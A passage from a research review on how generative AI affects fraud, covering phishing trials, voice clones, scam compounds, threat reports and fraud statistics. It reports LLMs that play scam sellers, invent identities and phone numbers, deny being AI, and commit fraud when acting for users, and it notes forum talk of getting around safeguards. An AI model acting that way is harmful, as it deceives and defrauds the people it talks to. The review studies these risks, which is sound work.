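The finding that AI matched the experts is uncertain too. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13 recipients (38%). The groups are too small to tell whether the error attracted clicks or those 11 people were just more inclined to click.

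The two experiments gave their experts different tasks, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether AI can match an expert. In Braunschweig, the expert researched each person. Heiding's experts wrote about a single research project, broad enough to interest people in many fields, and the AI's emails were far more personal than theirs. Heiding's AI was also a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it was given each participant's university and field, which they had stated when they signed up. A criminal starting with only an email address would more often find the wrong person or nothing.

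AI quickly got better at writing deceptive emails. Czybik and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Heiding with 112 people, in which emails by GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44%, while human-written emails using psychological techniques reached 79%. Heiding and colleagues also judged that they would have sent 25% of the AI emails unchanged in 2023 and 71% in 2024.

### A test on older people

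Older people lose large sums to fraud, but few experiments have tested AI phishing on them. In 2025, journalists at the news agency Reuters worked with Heiding to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported that about 11% of the volunteers clicked. For comparison, it cited data from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of test emails to their own staff, 5.8% of which fooled the recipient.

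That comparison makes the AI emails look more effective than they were. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in total, and that twelve people clicked. Proofpoint's 5.8% is a share of emails, and the equivalent figure for the older volunteers is slightly lower, at 4.5%.

Other features of the test could have raised or lowered the click rate. The journalists generated several dozen emails and used the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal might. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. The test shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing emails. It included no emails by human scammers and no younger volunteers, so it doesn't show whether AI fools older people more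 often than human scammers do, or whether older people are easier to fool than younger people.

### From a click to a loss

These experiments measure the share of people who respond to an attempt, not the share who lose money. An employee who clicks on a conference invitation might still close the page when asked for a card number.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people who click go on to lose money. Heiding and colleagues found none, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where typically 2.35% of visitors become customers. The share ranges from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. If 54% of recipients click, these shares would mean that between 0.3% and 4.3% of recipients lose money.

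Their estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable depends on this assumption and on the assumption that each victim loses $136. They also assumed that building the system would take about $16,000 worth of a programmer's time. An attacker would recover that cost after about 2,800 targets under the most favourable share, but only after about 46,000 under the least favourable. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation probably makes phishing look too profitable, because it leaves out the work of turning a click into money.

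A higher click rate may not produce a proportional rise in victims. Tailored emails, like the plausible ones in Herley's argument, may mainly attract people who later back out. They could also make people who click more likely to pay, because they trust the sender. Click rates would be the same in either case, so only a test that followed people further into the scam could show which effect occurs.

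People who give scammers their card details don't always lose money. One of the people who clicked in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had fallen for a real scam the previous Christmas. He entered his card details in response to an email about delivery fees he supposedly owed for a package, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

The results are also hard to apply to consumers outside the workplace. An LLM can tailor emails to university staff using public web pages that mention their projects and colleagues, but there may be almost nothing online about a retired bus driver. The click rate could also fall if tailored emails became common and people learned to distrust them.

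### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Voice clones could let a scammer skip building trust by imitating someone the victim already trusts, such as her daughter. For this to work, the clone has to sound like that person, and the victim must not notice that it is artificial.

Researchers usually test messages, voices and videos separately. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged an AI clone and the real voice it copied to be the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified AI voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

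The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often listeners match two real recordings of the same person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) measured both rates, using almost 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners. For each judgment, a listener heard a real recording of a public figure and then a second clip, and decided whether the speaker was the same.

| Second clip | Listeners who heard the same person |
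| --- | --- |
| Another recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A recording of someone else | 26% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% |

The "someone else" was always a person of the same sex and a similar age and background. The clone's score was about three-quarters of the way from the 26% for someone else to the 69% for the real person. Listeners were also unreliable with genuine voices, failing to match two real recordings of the same person 31% of the time.

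These rates imply that recognising a voice is weak evidence that a call is genuine. Suppose that one in ten urgent calls from "relatives" is a clone. A listener hears a match in 69% of the genuine calls and 59% of the cloned ones. Among the calls that sound right to her, the share of clones is

(0.1 × 0.59) / (0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.69) = 8.7%

Recognising the voice has therefore reduced the chance of a clone only from 10% to just under 9%.

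This calculation may be too pessimistic for close family. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the public figure who was speaking. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also used unfamiliar voices, argues that people reliably remember how their partners and friends sound, so a clone may convince them less. A less close relationship may give little protection. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) tested participants on a clone of a professor they knew, and they recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. These results don't show how well a frightened parent could judge a few seconds of a child's voice over the phone.

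Listeners can usually tell AI speech from human speech somewhat better than by guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. Many experiments find an accuracy between 60% and 80%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) summarises one in which 529 English- and Mandarin-speaking listeners were right 73% of the time. It also cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that put the average for audio at 62%, although that figure came from only eight results and had a wide margin of error.

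Listeners did much worse in an experiment that used the opening lines of scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short clips about bank problems, taxes and prizes to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The experiment used only two AI voices and two human speakers, and the humans read from scripts that included every "um", so some of them may have sounded stilted. The experiment is too small to show that scam calls are especially hard to judge.

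The AI voices in that experiment were stock voices that didn't imitate anyone. A scammer who pretends to work for a bank doesn't need to clone a voice, because the customer doesn't know how the bank's employee should sound. The AI caller only has to pass for human and keep the conversation going.

Listening tests also differ from real calls in ways that could make fake voices either easier or harder to detect. Participants know that some of the voices are artificial and listen for signs of it, whereas someone answering a real call has no such warning. But a woman who gets a call from someone who sounds like her daughter can ask a question that only her daughter could answer, or hang up and call her back. Still, Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people went along with scam calls even after expressing suspicion.

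### Video calls and the Arup case

Fraudsters also use deepfake video. The best-known loss involved the British engineering firm Arup. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call in which the financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. After the call, the employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million).

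The email alone left the employee doubtful, but the call persuaded them to pay. An experiment that measured only click rates would miss this effect. However, the victim was a company with millions to transfer, which made it worthwhile for the fraudsters to prepare a fake meeting for one employee. The case is little evidence of how often such calls would work on consumers, or even on other companies, because firms that see through a fake call have little reason to announce it.

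## Can AI conduct a whole scam conversation?

Romance-baiting scams depend on weeks of daily chat. Researchers have studied whether AI can take over this work by interviewing people who worked in scam operations and by having LLMs chat with volunteers or other LLMs.

### How a scam compound divides the work

Many romance-baiting scams come from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most after being trafficked to a compound. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

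The researchers call the three stages of the scam the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, workers message many strangers and find out who has money and seems lonely or trusting. They soon drop people who rarely reply or keep raising doubts, much as Herley's model predicts when conversation is expensive. In the line, they build a friendship or romance through weeks or months of daily chat. In the sinker, senior staff take over and press the victim to put more and more money into a fake investment platform.

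Gressel and colleagues worked out who did what in one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. They used floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that the division's personnel department confirmed. About 87%, or roughly 260 people, worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% ran the final stage, managed the workers, laundered the money and maintained the technology.

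Most of the work in the first two stages is text-based, and much of it follows a script. One Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue after extensive training in how to manipulate people emotionally. Compounds can put newcomers to work quickly because the scripts and playbooks make up for their lack of experience. An LLM could presumably follow the same scripts and playbooks.

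The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from a single division. It is also a share of staff, not of costs. Forced workers cost less than skilled managers and launderers, so a compound that replaced all its forced workers would probably save much less than 87% of its spending.

### What insiders said about LLMs

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. Managers, fearing government surveillance, told them to avoid Chinese models. Scammers also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face to convince targets that the person in the photographs was real.

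Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. None described an LLM running the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for every message.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so they are not a random sample of scam workers. Still, all 34 mentioned ChatGPT, which would be surprising if it were rare in the compounds. Their accounts show that LLMs were helping people to scam, which raises the number of victims each worker can handle. They don't show whether an LLM could do the job without the worker.

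### A week with a human and an LLM

Gressel and colleagues tested this on volunteers from a university community and its networks, who thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. One partner was a university staff member, and the other was a system built on two LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that posed as a human. Both followed a similar plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

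The 22 people who finished the study trusted the LLM more than the human, based on an overall score that averaged several questionnaires. If the volunteers really trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The LLM did best on emotional trust and on how connected people felt. Its lead on reliability was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

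The LLM also persuaded ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) to install its app, compared with four (18%) for the human partner. This result is less certain than the one for trust. In an exact test for paired answers, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. The two also recommended different kinds of app, the human a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful.

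The human partners were beginners with six hours of training, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota. The experiment therefore shows an LLM outperforming novices, and real scammers might have done better. But both LLMs were already old by late 2026, and newer ones might also do better.

Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM, and one called it "a very good listener". They may have trusted it because it was always attentive, rather than especially cunning. A worker with dozens of chats open can't give each person that much attention, but an LLM can. LLMs could therefore increase the share of people who pay, as well as reduce the cost of each failed attempt.

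The volunteers were also easier to keep talking than real targets would be, because they had agreed to chat every day. The experiment therefore skipped the early stage in which many targets stop replying. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, for reasons such as lack of time or interest, and the results exclude them. Real scams often last much longer than the experiment's seven days, which gives an LLM more chances to contradict itself.

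When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because nearly all the volunteers who had doubts during the week decided that their partner was human. One volunteer asked the LLM whether it was using AI to answer and believed its denial. In a separate check, the researchers asked three LLMs playing the same role five versions of the question each, and none ever admitted to being an AI. Still, the volunteers had evidently noticed some difference between their partners, and more people might act on such doubts if they came to expect LLMs in online friendships.

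The 46% shows that some people will do a small favour for an LLM they have talked to for a week. It is not an estimate of how many people would lose money, because the app they installed was free.

### A marketplace scam from first message to payment

Squire tested a much shorter scam, in which the LLM continued until the buyer paid. A seller advertises free garden furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance, but the furniture never arrives. Ten LLMs each played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same LLM playing the buyer. The seller asked for $70, or $35 with the rest due on delivery.

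In 737 conversations (61%), the buyer paid at least part of the fee in advance. The share was 73% excluding conversations where the seller refused to take part or stopped to warn the buyer. Only five conversations ended unresolved, and the typical successful one took three turns. Squire's running cost of about 2.5 cents per payment covers both sides of the conversation, but a real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. For the four cheapest models, the cost for both sides was under half a cent.

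The models behaved very differently.

| Model playing both sides | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or nothing settled | Buyer paid in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
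| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus usually turned the scam into an honest sale by letting the buyer pay for the furniture on delivery, so the buyer risked nothing. Counting only refusals would therefore make Opus look almost as willing as GPT to run the scam.

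These percentages don't estimate how many humans would pay, because all four types of buyer that Squire created wanted the furniture and were willing to pay a delivery fee on the right terms. The "cautious" buyer, for example, would accept a split payment, which the seller was free to offer. Unsurprisingly, this buyer paid in 92% of the conversations in which the seller cooperated. Because each model played both roles, a high rate could also mean that the model was a gullible buyer rather than a skilful seller.

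The more informative buyer is the "guarded" one, who wanted evidence of a real person who could be found again if something went wrong. This buyer paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along. Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always gave in and accepted payment on delivery, but Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented an identity. Kimi gave this buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16. However, the simulated buyers couldn't call the number. All 33 phone numbers the sellers invented were in a range reserved for fiction, so a human who called one would have reached nobody.

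It is debatable whether these models were willing to commit fraud. Their instructions never called the sale a scam, and an honest seller might also want a delivery fee in advance. But in 472 conversations, the seller's messages or private reasoning showed that it had recognised a possible scam. The buyer paid in 133 of those and did not pay in the other 339. Some sellers justified themselves by reasoning that they were honest. Sonnet, for example, reasoned that "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver. A scammer only needs the LLM to ask for the money, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

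Squire's scam took place entirely in text. Researchers she cites had earlier built AI voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish in tests.

### Will the models refuse?

In other tests, LLMs seem much less useful to criminals. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute asked 14 models for help with romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Another LLM scored each response from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use it. It gave 88.5% of the responses a 1 or 2, which meant a refusal or only general information.

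The two results are compatible because the studies gave the models different tasks. Mai and colleagues asked them to advise a would-be criminal at every stage of a crime, including how to avoid detection. Half of the questions stated the criminal purpose, and the models were more helpful when the questions disguised it. Squire's models only had to talk to a buyer, and most of what they wrote would fit an ordinary sale. A model might therefore refuse to plan a romance scam but still chat warmly with the victim.

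Filters that check for harmful content have the same weakness. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely available filters on several kinds of simulated conversation, with 250 of each kind. The best filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money. It flagged only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and all of those flags were for harmless content. The romance-baiting simulations covered only the hook and line stages, when a scammer's messages look like a friend's.

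Safety training made a large difference in the test by Mai and colleagues. The test included two open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, whose safeguards had already been removed. These gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% across all models. The AI Security Institute's web summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes such responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards. But the two altered models made up only about a fifteenth of the tests, so they can account for only about a quarter of the ready-to-use responses, and the rest came from models whose safeguards nobody had deliberately removed.

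LLMs sometimes commit fraud even when nobody asks them to. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) gave 20 models 159 scenarios, based on American court cases, in which a business could gain by misleading someone. In one, the model could describe product tests as "independent" although the company had paid for them. The models recommended fraud in 3.0% of cases when advising a user and wrote it into 14.7% of the messages they drafted. When they acted on the user's behalf, they committed it in 21.4% of cases. These scenarios are closer to deceptive marketing than to scams, but the results suggest that a model that rarely recommends fraud may still commit it more often when acting for a user.

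Kolt also found that telling the models to obey the law reduced fraud, while telling them to maximise profits increased it. In a scam, the fraudster writes those instructions. He also chooses the model, and the models' fraud rates in the test ranged from almost zero to more than 40%. The average rate therefore matters less to him than whether at least one capable model will comply. Grok's 120 refusals in Squire's experiment protect few people if he can switch to DeepSeek. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computers, no AI company can block his access.

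### Is an LLM cheaper than forced labour?

The insiders' point about cost may already be out of date. Squire paid about 1.7 cents per conversation for Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a little under 0.6 cents a turn if a conversation took three turns. The romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues simulated had 30 to 50 turns a day, so a day of chat with one victim would cost about 23 cents with Sonnet and about one cent with DeepSeek.

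Suppose that a forced worker costs a compound $10 a day in food, housing and guards, and keeps 30 chats going. Each chat then costs 33 cents a day. On these invented figures, Sonnet is slightly cheaper than the worker and DeepSeek is far cheaper. Long relationships would narrow the gap, because the LLM would also have to process a summary of earlier conversations. A compound that already has its buildings, guards and workers may also have little reason to switch to AI until police raids or rising costs force it to.

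### The final stage and the money

The case for replacing human labour is strongest in the hook (first contact) and the line (building trust), where LLMs already draft many of the messages and one has held volunteers' trust for a week. But no experiment has tested an LLM on strangers who could ignore its first message. These experiments also didn't require the LLM to obtain accounts that a dating site or marketplace would not close.

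It is harder to judge whether AI can carry out the sinker. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds give this stage only to their most skilled people, since one mistake can waste weeks of work. These specialists improvise when a victim hesitates, manage the fake platform and handle the laundering of the money. The researchers expect humans to keep doing this stage. But the insiders were describing what their bosses would risk, and their accounts don't show that an LLM has tried this stage and failed. The experiments are also limited evidence, because asking a volunteer to install an app is a weak substitute for asking her to invest her savings, and Squire's simulated buyers had no real money at stake. Neither experiment covered cash-out.

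If humans still handle the final stage, their limited time will affect who becomes a victim. If a compound has ten specialists who can each handle 20 victims a month, it can take large sums from only 200 people a month, however many LLM conversations it runs. Extra conversations would let the specialists choose richer victims, so losses per victim could rise while the number of victims stayed the same. That would be the opposite of the earlier prediction that most new victims of conversational scams would have little to lose.

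A small scam like Squire's needs no specialist, because the same short chat leads straight to a payment. Cheap conversation could therefore add victims sooner in marketplace scams than in romance-baiting, provided the scammer can keep his accounts open long enough to collect the money.

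## How widely do fraudsters use AI?

Nobody has counted the fraudsters who use AI, but researchers have read what criminals write to one another, AI companies have looked for fraud among their own users, and security firms have examined emails and payments. These methods detect different kinds of fraudsters, which explains much of the apparent disagreement in their findings.

### What criminals on open forums do with AI

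Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussion threads that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and later added data up to July 2026. An LLM had picked most of the threads they read, and those were overwhelmingly about writing code with AI. In the 600 threads they sampled without the LLM, other uses were far more common.

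They compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the extreme one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a Japanese animated series, a person can buy AI agents that run most of a criminal business with little human help. In the mild one, "Vibercrime", criminals use chatbots for coding and odd jobs, but their businesses work much as before. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI in plain language and paying little attention to the code it writes. A Stand-Alone Complex could make every step of a scam cheaper, including cash-out, while Vibercrime would mainly save criminals some time.

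Hughes and colleagues found little disruption up to mid-2026 and only faint signs of the Stand-Alone Complex. AI saved time for criminals who could already code, but beginners got little from it, partly because ready-made scripts were easier to use. They found nobody selling AI agents for cash-out in the data up to 2025. Some members discussed agents in 2026, mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots.

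Criminals adopted AI mainly for work they had already automated to a large extent. They used it to run social media bots, write opening messages to targets and fill websites with articles that climb the search rankings and earn advertising money. That money comes from advertisers, so the articles don't directly add to the number of consumer victims, although the same bots and websites can also promote scams.

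Some romance scammers used chatbots to reply to more people at once, though forum members warned that a complicated question could expose the chatbot. Others used AI to make a smaller number of conversations more convincing. One described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making a live deepfake video call. Scammers also used AI to get fake accounts past identity checks. By contrast, members' discussions of using voice clones and deepfakes to defraud companies were mostly about news stories.

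### Safeguards and saturation

Hughes and colleagues argue that the safeguards on mainstream models have slowed criminals down. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open models they could run on their own computers, but these were slower and less useful. Several sellers had offered chatbots made for crime, and the apparent developers of one admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Members also sold forbidden AI images to people who presumably couldn't make them. The researchers suggest tracking the price of such services to see how well safeguards work.

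Most of this evidence concerns hacking tools and forbidden images. Safeguards have probably slowed scams less, because a scammer's friendly messages look harmless.

Most of the evidence for saturation comes from members' complaints about money. From 2024, people who ran advertising-funded websites reported falling income. They responded by using AI to produce even more pages, which pushed the market closer to saturation. They also blamed Google's AI summaries and chatbots for taking their visitors, so competition among fraudsters explains only part of the decline. Romance scammers said that some potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, and that others had become warier after seeing so much automated content. Some members concluded that conversation with a real human had become more valuable.

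People who find a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it, so posts on the forums may understate how useful AI is. Low profits also don't imply few victims, since many scammers may be competing for victims.

The amount of discussion about a method is a poor guide to whether it works. Talk of mass-producing articles fell steadily after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method worked and people no longer needed advice. Talk of criminal chatbots also fell, but they found little sign that the chatbots had ever been useful. They could tell the two cases apart only by reading the threads.

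### Scam networks on ChatGPT and Claude

AI companies can see scams that don't appear on the forums, because scammers use their chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Men who clicked on a social media advert reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where automated replies and human staff using ChatGPT kept them talking. A "mentor", who also used ChatGPT, then pressed them to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks". The network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and writing daily reports on how much more money each target might be able to pay.

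Insiders from scam compounds described a similar division of labour, but here a chatbot had taken over some of the early work. The chatbot also handled first contact with strangers, which the experiments left out, although these men had already responded to an advert. OpenAI's investigators thought the targeted adverts were a key reason people engaged with the scam, and that AI-generated content alone was not decisive.

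Another network in the same report posed as at least six law firms that recovered money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, sometimes asking it to write like a lawyer. The network also made a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a third network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, which ran romance, investment, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. Its members generated images of forged passports and legal notices. They also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

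The size of these operations is uncertain because OpenAI's main evidence is what the scammers typed. It estimates that the dating network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but elsewhere in the report it says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time. The Poipet network may also have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI could not verify the losses in any of these cases.

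Anthropic has found similar uses of its Claude models. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and services that create false identities. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes an Eastern European recruitment scam whose operators had Claude rewrite their clumsy English to sound like a native speaker's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports a network of fake dating apps.

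The 2026 report also suggests how AI could increase card fraud. In one case, hackers took millions of payment card records from a technology company and demanded a ransom. Another hacker, whom Anthropic links to the same criminal collective, ran an online shop for stolen card details. If AI makes such thefts easier, unauthorised fraud could rise as well, contrary to the earlier expectation of little change. However, Anthropic doesn't show that anyone used these cards to buy anything.

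### What the companies cannot see

Threat reports can't show how common these uses are. A company sees only the accounts on its own service, and it has to recognise a scam before it can report one. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network only after a tip from WhatsApp. Criminals increasingly use several models for one operation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each company may see only part of it. No AI company can see a scammer who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

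The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so routine translation is probably underrepresented. For a separate analysis of hacking, it studied 832 banned accounts and left out others for which it had too little detail. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

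OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises.

### How much spam is machine-written?

The share of malicious emails written by AI is easier to estimate than the share of fraudsters who use it. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated the email share with the email security company Barracuda. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* explains that they trained a detector using spam from before ChatGPT and applied it to malicious emails sent between early 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by the end of this period LLMs were generating at least 51% of spam, but only about 14% of emails in which a fraudster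 impersonates someone such as a manager or supplier to get money from a company.

These percentages don't show whether people received more spam. If a spammer still sends 100 emails a day but an LLM now writes 51 of them, the machine-written share is 51% and the volume hasn't changed. Spam also includes unwanted advertising for real products, and the detector may count emails that a person wrote and an LLM only polished. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the estimate reveals little about other languages, where AI might help fraudsters more.

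The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. Herley's theory predicts this for scammers who still have people answer the replies, although the researchers didn't test whether the stories stayed absurd. Barracuda says attackers also seem to try different wordings to see which get past filters and attract more clicks.

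Far fewer attackers seem to have tailored their emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) sampled 6,000 real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, and classified 3,937 of them as spear phishing. LLM judges rated only 8.6% of these as personalised, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails that LLMs wrote for the study using people's public social media posts. Some of the real emails appear to date from before 2023, so the personalised share could be higher now.

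The gap matters because in the Braunschweig trial only tailoring clearly affected clicks. If most attackers use LLMs only to correct or reword their emails, LLMs could write half of all spam without creating many new victims.

### Do scams that buy AI tools make more money?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has compared scams whose operators buy AI tools with scams whose operators don't appear to. Burns Koven (2026) presented the results to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. The tools include face-swapping software, deepfake technology and LLMs, and many of the sellers are Chinese vendors on Telegram. The sellers are part of a larger market where scammers can also buy lists of potential victims, social media accounts, web hosting and money laundering. So-called guarantee services host the advertisements and hold payments in escrow,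 and customers leave reviews.

Scams with a visible cryptocurrency payment to an AI vendor took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams. (This figure is unrelated to the "4.5 times" from the phishing experiment.) Chainalysis compared different operations, and larger ones have more money to spend on tools. They also make more payments, which gives analysts more chances to find a link to an AI vendor. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the interpretation in The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* that the gap reflects "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

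An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose AI has no effect on a scam's income, and there are 100 large scams that take $5 million each and 900 small ones that take $500,000 each. Analysts find a payment to an AI vendor in 60% of the large scams and 5% of the small ones. The scams where they find a payment then average $3.07 million and the others $0.70 million, a ratio of 4.4.

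Chainalysis's figures for other tools support the same conclusion. In dollar terms, it rates scams that buy social media accounts in bulk as 238 times more effective than regular scams, and those that use phishing kits as 688 times more effective. Phishing kits can help. One of them, Lighthouse, offers hundreds of templates for fake websites, and criminals used it to create about 200,000 sites in 20 days. But the ratios more plausibly reflect large operations buying more of everything. If they measured the effect of each tool, a phishing kit would be about 150 times as powerful as AI, although Chainalysis may not have calculated all the ratios in the same way.

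The AI-linked scams also received about nine times as many payments a day (35.1 against 3.89) and had about nine times the median daily income ($4,838 against $518). Burns Koven takes this as a sign that AI helps scammers handle more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. However, dividing income by payments gives roughly $138 per payment with AI and $133 without. The calculation mixes medians with averages, but it suggests that victims didn't pay much more at a time. AI may have helped scammers persuade more people to pay, but a larger staff could have done the same.

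The comparison could also hide an effect of AI. Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, so Chainalysis counts them as scams without a link. A better test would follow scams before and after their first purchase from an AI vendor and compare them with similar-sized scams that never bought from one.

### Small operators and scam compounds

OpenAI repeatedly found in its threat reports that criminals were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. Hughes and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their forum study.

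The sources differ mainly in whom they observed. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that these reveal little about closed groups or larger criminal organisations. Scam compounds, where insiders described workers using ChatGPT every day, are largely absent from their data. The researchers reasoned that if AI tools were transforming crime, people would be selling them on the forums. Chainalysis did find a market for AI tools, but many of the sellers were on Telegram, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some criminal communities may have moved there.

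The two groups also earn very different amounts. Some AI schemes on the forums bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, whereas even the scams without a visible link to an AI vendor averaged $719,000 in Chainalysis's data. AI could therefore greatly increase the total stolen without much change on the forums.

The forums are better evidence on whether AI is bringing new people into fraud, because many beginners go there for help. In the first half of 2026, newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results from AI coding tools. Other members said they had finished a project with AI but found no way to make money from it. In a typical thread about personal finances, some members mentioned doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

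## Have fraud rates risen since generative AI became common?

Fraud in England and Wales rose from about 6.5 incidents per 100 adults in the year to March 2024 to 9.2 in the year to June 2026, according to the national crime survey. Nearly three-quarters of the increase was in bank account and payment card fraud, where the fraudster usually has no contact with the victim. British banks and American authorities have also recorded increases, but these began at different times, and a small number of very large losses account for much of the American increase.

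### The victim survey in England and Wales

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is the best consistent measure of fraud, with comparable figures since the year to March 2017. The Office for National Statistics publishes the number of incidents, which rose from 3.4 million that year to 4.5 million in the latest year. The rates in the table are these counts divided by 49 million adults, the population that the survey's other recent estimates imply.

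| Year to | All fraud, per 100 adults | Bank and credit account fraud | Other fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2017 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| March 2024 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
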